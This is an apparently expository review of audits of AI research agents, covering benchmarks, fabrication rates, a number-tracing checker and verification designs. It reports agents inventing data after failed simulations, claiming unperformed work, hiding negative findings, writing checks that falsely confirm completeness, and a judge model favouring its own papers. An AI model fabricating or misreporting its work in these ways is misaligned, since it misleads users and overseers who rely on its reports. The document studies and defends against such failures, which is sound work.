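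In one of its successes, Kosmos drew too strong a conclusion from a sound calculation. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, using data from a study that was unpublished at the time. Its estimates of how much the main chemicals changed were almost identical to those of the human researchers. Like them, it concluded that the cooled brains were probably recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out the alternative, that the brains were making these molecules from scratch, because it found no strong correlation between the raw materials and the products. But the data contained only the amount of each chemical at a single moment, and settling the question requires measurements of how fast one turns into another. Checking the code behind the claim would have confirmed the correlations without revealing that they could not support the conclusion.

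New data provide a stronger check. Kosmos found that genes in a family that helps maintain cell membranes become less active with age in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain. It proposed that this change marks neurons for removal by immune cells. The researchers found the same pattern, with a smaller effect, in mouse data from another laboratory, and a similar pattern in people at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. These checks measured gene activity, so they support the pattern but do not show that immune cells remove the neurons. The researchers also had their data-analysis agent test the claim repeatedly. Repeating an analysis on the original data can catch a coding error or an unstable method, but it cannot show whether the pattern exists elsewhere.

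### Picking out the main finding

An interpretation can also fail by leaving out what matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI repeated its test with newer models in November 2026. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

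A report can miss the key finding even when every sentence in it is true, so this error is not a hallucination. It still affects what readers learn, and checks for false statements would not detect it. Shuffled data cannot help either, because the task is to decide which of several real results deserves attention. Epoch AI had people who knew the work grade the output by hand. Hong also reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so replacing those graders with a model that chooses between its own draft and a person's would work poorly.

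## Audits of finished AI-written analyses

An agent that carries out a whole project leaves behind a paper, the code and logs of what ran. An auditor who compares them can find errors that a reader of the paper alone would miss. Audits from 2026 found that agents' papers very often don't match their own code and logs. Invented results are less common, but their frequency depends heavily on the model and on what the auditor counts as invented.

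### Fifteen open problems

Most benchmarks compare an answer with a known one, but research that nobody has done has no known answer. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. One proposal was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the criteria for a successful study.

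Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions, including a rule that every number in its own paper must trace to a log entry. The agents had internet access and no time limit. If one stopped early, the software could restart it up to five times.

Each paper then faced three separate tests, which the researchers call gates:

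- Integrity: the paper, code and logs agree, and the agent has not fabricated anything or made claims that nobody can verify.
- Completeness: the agent has supplied all the required files, such as a plan dated before the final tests and a training log for each random seed.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Each gate is a checklist, and a paper passes only if it satisfies every item.

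| Gate | Papers that satisfied every item | Papers that satisfied at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the papers by the other six agents passed.

A long checklist is hard to pass in full. If an agent satisfies 98% of items and its errors are independent, a paper has a 67% chance of passing a 20-item list ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). GPT-6 Astra satisfied about 98% of its integrity items, and four of its 15 papers failed. But requiring papers to pass every item explains little of the overall result, because 104 papers satisfied less than 90% of their items. The six agents with no passing papers satisfied 54% to 67% of the items.

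### How the papers failed

In 90 of the 135 papers, the description of the work did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented values typed into the code as if a program had computed them. Some papers had more than one of these problems.

Reporting work that was never done is fabrication. A number that contradicts the logs may be a fabrication or a misattribution, and Lee and colleagues did not count the two separately.

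Some of the false claims came from checks that the agents had designed badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

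Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs, drawn from 105 of the papers. In 58 runs, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or complete. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9, yet Sol satisfied far more of the items.

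The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which graded each paper four times and passed an item only if at least three verdicts were favourable. It was also one of the nine agents, and it gave its own papers the highest scores. To test the grading, the researchers asked the scientists to read papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal.

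The scientists' assessments are good evidence that the papers fell short scientifically. They are weaker evidence for the integrity results, because the scientists did not audit the code and logs. The scientists also read papers from only three agents, not including GPT-6 Astra, so its lead could still partly reflect a bias towards its own work.

### From a failed simulation to an invented file

When an agent has to reproduce a published result, it has less freedom and the correct numbers are known. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the data. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, and a grading agent compared the agents' work with the physicists' code and results.

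The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and only 21% for accurate data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but the study is still useful for its account of how agents come to fabricate data:

1. The agent writes a plausible simulation, which crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly.
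2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fills the output file using a simplified formula, fixed values or a curve that it has fitted by hand.
3. The file has the right format, so the task looks finished.

One task required a method called DMRG, which calculates the properties of a chain of quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along it to refine the result. The agent's function for these sweeps only repeated the warm-up stage. The plotting scripts then did not use the simulation, and instead drew exponential curves with decay rates the agent had written into the code. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had explicitly forbidden such output.

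Deleting the simulation's output before rerunning the scripts would reveal the fabrication. If the figures still appear, they do not depend on the simulation. Rerunning the scripts without deleting the output would not reveal this, because they would draw the same curves as before.

Qiu and colleagues found fabrication in "several tasks" but did not count the cases. Ordinary mistakes also contributed to the low scores for data. In one task, the agent left out a step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the expected time window. The program reported almost zero intensity and no error. The agent would have noticed the mistake if it had checked the pulse's position.

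### Eight hundred research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* counts invented results. It covers 100 tasks based on published papers whose findings the researchers withheld from the agents. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted each task, making 800 runs. Claude Opus 5 then examined the code, logs, data and report from each run.

The researchers sorted the problems into 45 patterns with four kinds of cause: claims that do not match the evidence, shallow reasoning, shortcuts and overclaiming, and engineering faults. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the problems. The table shows some of the other patterns.

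| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| The agent exaggerated its findings or hid negative ones | 78.1% |
| The code did not implement the method described | 72.1% |
| The report made claims that no run supported | 60.5% |
| The agent invented a citation or an experimental step while writing the report | 39.0% |
| The agent invented metrics, tables or charts | 15.6% |

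Invented metrics, tables and charts ranked 34th of the 45 patterns, with 125 cases. The rate ranged from 3 runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The researchers' example is the meta-analysis with made-up averages, which the agent calculated from an assumed weight gain for the untreated animals. They consider even this case borderline, because other inputs were real and the agent called the step a reconstruction.

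The 15.6% figure excludes much fabrication because invented steps and sources are counted in separate categories. In a study of two historical texts, for example, an agent reported checking its results by cataloguing 30 statements from one text and 14 from the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the agent had assigned itself. An automatic grader still gave the project full marks.

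The rates for the most common patterns are probably too high, because the judge was told to list 25 to 40 problems per run. A program normally rejected its analysis if it listed fewer than 28, and the next attempt then had to list at least five more. A judge with this quota would find many faults in almost any project, even a good one. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of the patterns it reported matched theirs, but the researchers do not give the agreement for each pattern.

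Another weakness of the 82.5% figure for flaws left unfixed is that it could count an agent that followed its instructions exactly. The instructions for the final stage required the agent to add a review naming the weakest point in its argument, but did not require it to correct the report afterwards.

The result can still mislead readers. One agent compared ways to forecast how much heating and cooling a building needs, and opened its abstract with the finding that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The agent knew that the neural network had barely learned anything and called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but it left the abstract unchanged.

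### Two projects that ended in negative results

Not every audit found dishonest reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results, and Kirgis's team examined the model's raw output and the code.

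The team found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents began with ambitious claims, dropped them when the tests failed and reported negative results. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative finding. These results surprised the team, as 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiments that the agents would select favourable results or search for significant ones.

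The main agents delegated some of the work to other agents, which made up or misreported results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five errors before the final draft. The study had no run without those instructions, so it cannot show how many errors would otherwise have reached the papers.

Both papers reported their work honestly, but their conclusions were unsound, and the reviewers rejected them. The aim of one project was to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few signals from inside the model failed in real experiments, the agent argued that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this unsupported conclusion "a huge leap".

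Two projects are too few to show that fabrication is rare. If agents fabricated results in 30% of such projects, two projects would both be free of fabrication about half the time.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tested agents on research topics taken from machine-learning workshops. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of tasks. That figure covers 2025 agents and includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it does not measure how often current agents fabricate results.

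The table shows how much the studies differ.

| Study | Agents | Task | Judge | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | Coding agents from 2025 | Machine-learning research | Language models scored the papers | Tasks with fabricated or invalidated results | About 80% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Six, the best using GPT-5.3-Codex | Reproducing a physics paper | An agent with experts' code and data | Average score | 34% for the best agent |
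| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | An open machine-learning question | Original authors, and researchers who read the logs | Projects with significant reward hacking | 0 of 2 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 | A question or target from a published paper | Claude Opus 5 | Runs with invented metrics, tables or charts | 125 of 800 |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra | An open problem set by a scientist | GPT-6 Astra with scientists' criteria | Papers with any integrity failure | 114 of 135 |

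Three of these studies included Claude Opus 4.8. It failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*, invented metrics, tables or charts in 3 of its 100 AutoResearch runs, and did no significant reward hacking in its two long projects. These rates of 100%, 3% and 0% differ so much that their average, 34%, does not describe the model's behaviour in any of the studies.

The first two results are more consistent than they look, because both audits often found a mismatch between the paper and the code. All 15 papers that failed the integrity check had this problem, and the AutoResearch judge found it in 63 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs. The model apparently often described its work inaccurately but seldom made up a whole set of results. Users of such a model should therefore compare the methods section with the code, as well as check that the numbers exist.

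There are also signs of improvement, though not with every release. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 satisfied 65% of the integrity items, Opus 5 satisfied 60%, and Opus 5.5, the newest of the three, satisfied 90%. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 ran in the same agent software on the same problems, so the model itself probably accounts for most of the difference between them.

### What causes the errors, and how common they are in ordinary use

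The audits record errors but don't establish their causes, because many things can go wrong in a long project and the auditors did not change one condition at a time, as the experiments on broken tools did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of their early instructions as a task goes on. That would explain why an agent hard-codes results after being told not to, but they did not test the idea. One test would be to repeat the instruction halfway through the task.

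*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* traces most failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", in which an agent would check its results against the evidence and revise its plan. The paper attributes this weakness to the models rather than the agent software, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. However, six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one program. All the open-ended tasks also used the same six-stage instructions. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of the model, the software and the instructions. None of these audits examined a model's internal activity, so they provide no evidence for or against superposition.

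The rates in ordinary use could be much lower. These tasks were difficult, though not designed to tempt agents into fabrication, and the agents worked on them alone for hours or days. The agents also had to deliver something. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not abstain, which may have pushed one of them to write a paper about a negative result. Someone who asks for a single chart and looks at the code faces a different risk. Measuring that risk would require a random sample of real jobs with their logs, which none of these studies had.

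### Errors in papers by people

People also publish numbers that contradict their own evidence. The best-known measurement comes from statcheck, a program that finds statistical tests in a paper and recalculates their p-values. For example, if a paper gives a t-statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, statcheck calculates 0.055 and flags the difference, which matters because 0.055 is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

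Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from papers in eight journals. About half of those papers contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In about one paper in eight, the error may have changed whether the result was significant.

This half is not directly comparable with the 63% of papers in *Into the Unknown* whose numbers contradicted the evidence (85 of 135). Statcheck compares numbers printed side by side, and many of the mismatches it finds could be typing or rounding errors. The judge in *Into the Unknown* also had the code and logs, so it could detect many more kinds of error. A psychology paper could pass statcheck even if its authors had run a different analysis from the one they described.

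None of the 2026 audits applied its checklist to papers by people, so nobody knows whether agents make these errors more often than human analysts do. Lee and colleagues could test this by using the same judge to compare each original paper with its code, then counting the mismatches as they did for the agents. They already have the 15 original papers and much of the code and data.

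## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

The integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems, did not distinguish invented numbers from real results that an agent had attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues made this distinction in a sample of 18 papers from the benchmark. For each of 256 numbers, they searched the agents' files for the result that the sentence or table described.

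### Real values in the wrong place

The annotators gave each number one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The files contain the value, but as the result of something else, such as another run or metric | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

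Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The researchers had oversampled numbers that their automatic checker certified, so they reweighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. The share then fell to 81%.

One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching value in the files, 0.0453, was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. In other cases, agents reported the result from a single random seed as the average over several.

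These examples are convincing, but the 81% may overstate how often agents misattribute real results. A large project's files contain so many numbers that an invented value will often match one by chance. When the researchers slightly altered reported values to make them certainly wrong, about 87% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An agent that invented all its unsupported numbers could therefore produce nearly the same 89%. In one case labelled "wrong source", a paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the match was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have taken the number from there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such matches as few but do not count them, and a count would make the estimate much more reliable.

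The labels seem fairly reliable. Both annotators belonged to the research team, but neither saw the checker's verdicts, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source", so the count of traceable numbers may be slightly too high. All the papers came from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, so the shares could differ in other fields.

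### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic check is to search the output files for the reported value. In the researchers' two test samples, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It shows that a value is in the files but not where it came from, so it would also miss the hospital agent's misattributed 21%.

### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same paper and files.

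The program extracts every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters for a number in prose, and the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table.

It then indexes the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their file names and labels. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because finding a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also excludes bulk data, such as spreadsheet files with more than 200 rows.

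A recorded value $u$ matches a reported value $v$ with $d$ decimal places if it rounds to $v$:

$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}$$

For percentages the program also tries $100u$, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It then scores each match by how many words the two contexts share:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E| \cdot |C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words that label the recorded value. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. The program keeps the highest score, $S$.

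Files often contain many similar numbers with similar labels, so a wrong value could score well by luck. To allow for this, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. They differ from it by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. The program then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least } S}{11}$$

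It certifies the number if $S$ is at least 0.12 and $p$ is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the lowest possible values of $p$ are 1/11 (about 0.09) and 2/11 (about 0.18), so the reported value has to outscore all ten. A person should review any number that fails either test.

### Three numbers worked through

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. An output file held the value 0.87487, which differs by 0.00003, within the tolerance of 0.00005. The value's label, "half_chain_entropy_bits", shared enough words with the paper's sentence to score 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the program certified the number.

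Another paper reported 0.1000 for a raw-sensor encoder. The best of this number's 24 matches was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The program correctly left the number uncertified, but the score was only 0.01 below the threshold.

The hospital example shows how a wrong number can pass the check. Suppose the result file holds three rates: `telephoned_readmission_rate` is 0.15, `other_readmission_rate` is 0.25 and `overall_readmission_rate` is 0.21. The agent writes that the readmission rate for telephoned patients was 21%. The sentence has four content words (readmission, rate, telephoned, patients), and the label of the overall rate shares two of them. Ignoring the file name, the score is $2/\sqrt{5 \cdot 4} \approx 0.45$, far above the threshold.

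The decoys prevent a mistake here because they include 15%, which matches the correct entry and scores $3/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.75$. The program therefore does not certify the 21%. But if the agent had written 21.0%, the decoys would have run only from 20.0% to 22.0%. None would have matched an entry, so the program would have certified the wrong rate. A better design might first find the entry whose label best fits the sentence and then compare its value with the reported one.

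### How well it works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before they labelled any numbers. Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The 85 include 29 from papers that the researchers sampled only after the rules were final, and 27 of those 29 were traceable. The trade-off for this precision is that the program found only about a third of the traceable numbers.

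The researchers also measured what each part of the program contributes, using all 211 numbers that were real claims. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered values that each version accepted.

| Version | Accepted | Traceable | Unsupported | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
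| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

The context score reduces misattribution the most, cutting the unsupported numbers from 48 to 8. Adding the decoy test removes only one more unsupported number and loses 17 traceable ones. The decoy test is useful for rejecting numbers that no experiment produced, reducing acceptance of altered values from 18.9% to 1.3%. Someone who trusts that an agent's numbers are real, and worries only about where they came from, could leave out the decoy test.

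Matching exact words also worked better than comparing meanings. The researchers replaced the word score with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, this version certified 21 numbers, while the original certified 57. A label such as "rel_l2_std" differs from the label for a mean by a single abbreviation, and that difference can easily be lost in a general-purpose embedding.

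### Adding a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries for each number. On the same 129 claims, the model accepted 97% of the traceable numbers. Across the whole sample, however, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them values from the wrong source, while the program accepted 7.

The model's errors are partly a result of accepting far more numbers. On the 129 claims, 89% of the numbers that each method accepted were traceable, so neither was more precise than the other. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

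| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program certifies | 51 of 52 traceable | 0 of 5 traceable |
| Program does not certify | 40 of 50 traceable | 3 of 22 traceable |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the remaining numbers for human review. The breakdown favours a stricter rule, certifying a number only when both methods accept it. The model rejected five numbers that the program had certified, and all five were unsupported, so the stricter rule would have removed five of the program's six errors without losing any traceable numbers. Five cases are too few to be sure that this would hold elsewhere, but the rule takes little effort to try.

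The model judges only the top three entries from the program's search. If the true source is not among them, the model cannot find it.

### When the program does not certify a number

Of the 126 numbers that the program did not certify, 80 were traceable. Treating "not certified" as "false" would therefore be wrong more often than right, and could lead someone to reject sound work or accuse an agent of inventing results it had obtained. Uncertified numbers are still worth checking first, since 37% of them were unsupported, compared with 8% of the certified ones.

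The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, the program found the right entry but that entry's score was too low, typically because the sentence reported several results. In 18, another entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague label. In the other six, decoys scored as well as the real value because the files contained dense grids of similar results.

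The program skips whole numbers, so it misses some false claims. In one of the benchmark's papers, an agent claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Such claims have to be checked separately against the configuration files and logs.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on 99 papers containing 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of the numbers in an average GPT-6 Astra paper and 63% in an average GPT-5.6 Sol paper, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers. They argue that the gap is not just a result of these agents' files being easier for the program to read, because in the labelled sample it certified about half of the traceable numbers for Sol and about half for the other agents.

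That comparison is weak evidence. The researchers chose the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were ones the program had certified, which pushes the result towards the same figure for every agent. Also, if the program had found only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Part of the gap may therefore come from clearer labels or simpler sentences. To measure this properly, the researchers would need to label a random sample of each agent's numbers.

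The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show why it matters which numbers an auditor checks. The benchmark's judge rated the model's papers highly for integrity, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it examined mainly the headline results. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers, some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others had been calculated by the agent while writing and never saved. They suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly but makes many of its other numbers harder to trace, though 14 numbers are too few to settle this.

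### Traceable numbers that are wrong

A certificate means that a recorded result supports the number, but the experiment behind it may still be flawed. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse data on 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease. The numbers in its summaries matched the execution logs in nearly all of the 17 completed runs. This suggests that misattribution is less of a problem in a short analysis, where the model has few similar results to confuse.

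The code was less reliable. In seven of the nine runs in which Claude wrote its own plan, one analysis included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. In six of those runs, the researchers traced the shortfall to a strict inequality at the boundary of the group. In another run, the code split the follow-up periods too finely, which raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867. Every number in these summaries could be traced to a log, so a provenance check would not have revealed either error.

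A label in a result file can also be false. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents that, after failing to download a file, put random numbers in variables named like the output of a climate model. Their software now scans the code for this pattern and stops the run. A checker that compares words would be more likely to approve such values because their names match the text so well.

To catch errors like these, someone has to read or rerun the code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, had a coding agent do this for 6,978 results and figure labels in 144 AI-written papers. It found contradictions in 1,479 of them (21.2%). In 1,174 of these cases, the code did something other than what the paper described. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its script had produced that number by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. The contradiction was in the reported result itself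 in only 206 cases, and 86% of those conflicted with the stored logs or files.

Chen and colleagues call all of these contradictions fabrications, using the word much more broadly than for results that an agent never obtained. In a test on 30 papers, experts confirmed 142 of the 144 contradictions the method flagged. They did not search for any it had missed, so its recall is unknown.

### Inserting results instead of retyping them

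Much of this checking is needed because agents retype their results as they write. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store each result under a descriptive key and that software insert the value into the report. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found but did not test it.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer asked for ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The writing agent often invented them, and its review scores rose. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results did not reliably stop this unless it also received enough correct information about the experiments.

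*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses software to enforce the link between each reported number and the run that produced it. The system records every value from the experiments in a registry, sorted by experimental condition, which the writing agent can read but not change. Software builds the tables from the registry and checks every number in the draft against it. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the paper.

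In a test on ten topics, five papers reached the acceptance score without this check, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had recorded. With the check, three papers reached the score, and a manual audit found no fabricated values. The sample is small, but it shows how invented results can make a paper look better.

The registry did not prevent a meaningless comparison. In one paper, a faulty experiment gave exactly zero bias for all eight methods it compared. The registry accepted the zeros because they were real measurements.

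An earlier system labels every number before the writing begins. In *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024), the writing model must link each number in the results section to its label, and a program checks that they match. If the model needs a derived figure, such as an odds ratio, it writes the formula and software calculates the value. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", which stops the run. A reader can follow the links from a number to its table, then to the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

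Neither method guarantees that the agent chooses the right result. The hospital agent could still insert `overall_readmission_rate` into a sentence about telephoned patients. Many agents in *Into the Unknown* inserted values with macros, which are named placeholders in the source of a paper, and this did not eliminate unsupported numbers from the benchmark. But a key shows which result the agent chose, so a reviewer could notice the word "overall" without opening the data.

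Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose saving each claim as a separate record that names the exact row and value it depends on. A program could then list every claim whose evidence is missing or gives a different value. They have not tested this design, but parts of it need no new technology. For *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), for example, a script printed the empirical results from stored files, and a table published with the code gives the source field and rounding rule for each number.

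## Models and people as checkers, and complete verification pipelines

A record that links a number to its run shows where the number came from, but not whether the conclusion drawn from it is true. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, call this the "verification gap". A programmer can run software against tests in seconds, and each failed test rules out a wrong program. An agent can also repeat a data analysis quickly, but every analysis depends on choices about the sample, the adjustments and the statistical model, and there are often many defensible options. More analysis therefore tends to add plausible explanations instead of eliminating them. Fa and Culjak argue that only experiments designed to distinguish between the explanations can reliably eliminate any.

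In one illustration of the problem, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. Both succeeded with methods that an epidemiologist could defend. The table gives their results in the same units.

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
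|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no association | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe these conclusions as conflicting. The second interval contains the first estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. Even a large rise of 50 nmol/L would go with a fall of only about 0.2 points on a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. Only the wording conflicts, because "no evidence of an association" is easy to read as "no association". A reader who received only one report would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

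Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent should come with a record of serious attempts to refute it, since agents can make these attempts as easily as they make claims. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to break it. Sequential falsification already implements part of this proposal with existing data.

Their view of what analysis can achieve is a little too pessimistic. In the hospital example, splitting the existing table by length of stay was enough to remove the support for the claim that telephone calls prevent readmissions, though only a trial could show whether the calls have an effect not visible in the table.

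### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics is at the other extreme. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. There was no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code ran to about 17 million lines, and written versions exceeded 250,000 pages (Torres, *No. 035*, 2026). No person could have checked that much by reading, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day, in an announcement expressing "full confidence" in it (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

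The checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement in the code match the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's core?

Software does most of the checking for the last three questions. People who understand the mathematics have to answer the first, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines.

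In data analysis, the equivalent of Buzzard's first question is often the hardest part. Code can establish that 15% of telephoned patients were readmitted, but not that comparing raw readmission rates is a fair way to test whether the calls work. The hospital agent wrongly assumed that it was.

Models can also help with proofs that no computer can check directly. Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, in which readers using AI models reported problems within hours. A specific objection is useful even from an unreliable checker because a mathematician can examine the disputed step, whereas a verdict of "correct" gives them nothing to examine.

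### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest check is to ask the same model again and use semantic entropy to measure how much its answers differ in meaning. Suppose five runs of the hospital analysis produce fabricated odds ratios of 0.48, 0.51, 0.44, 0.53 and 0.48. The entropy is 1.33, not far below the maximum of 1.61 for five answers, so the check flags the ratios. If all five runs also end with the conclusion that the calls prevent readmissions, that conclusion has zero entropy and passes the check.

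Chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2023, tests the separate facts in one answer:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes short questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately, without the draft in its context window, so that it cannot copy its earlier claims.
4. It rewrites the draft wherever the new answers disagree with it.

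For the non-existent 2019 trial, one question might be how many patients took part. A model that had made up the figure of 4,000 would probably give a different number this time. But if its training had left it with a strong false association, it would give the same false answer again. Separating the questions from the draft prevents copying, but every answer still comes from the same weights. A developer can turn the check into external verification by having the model answer each question with a database search or a calculation on the table.

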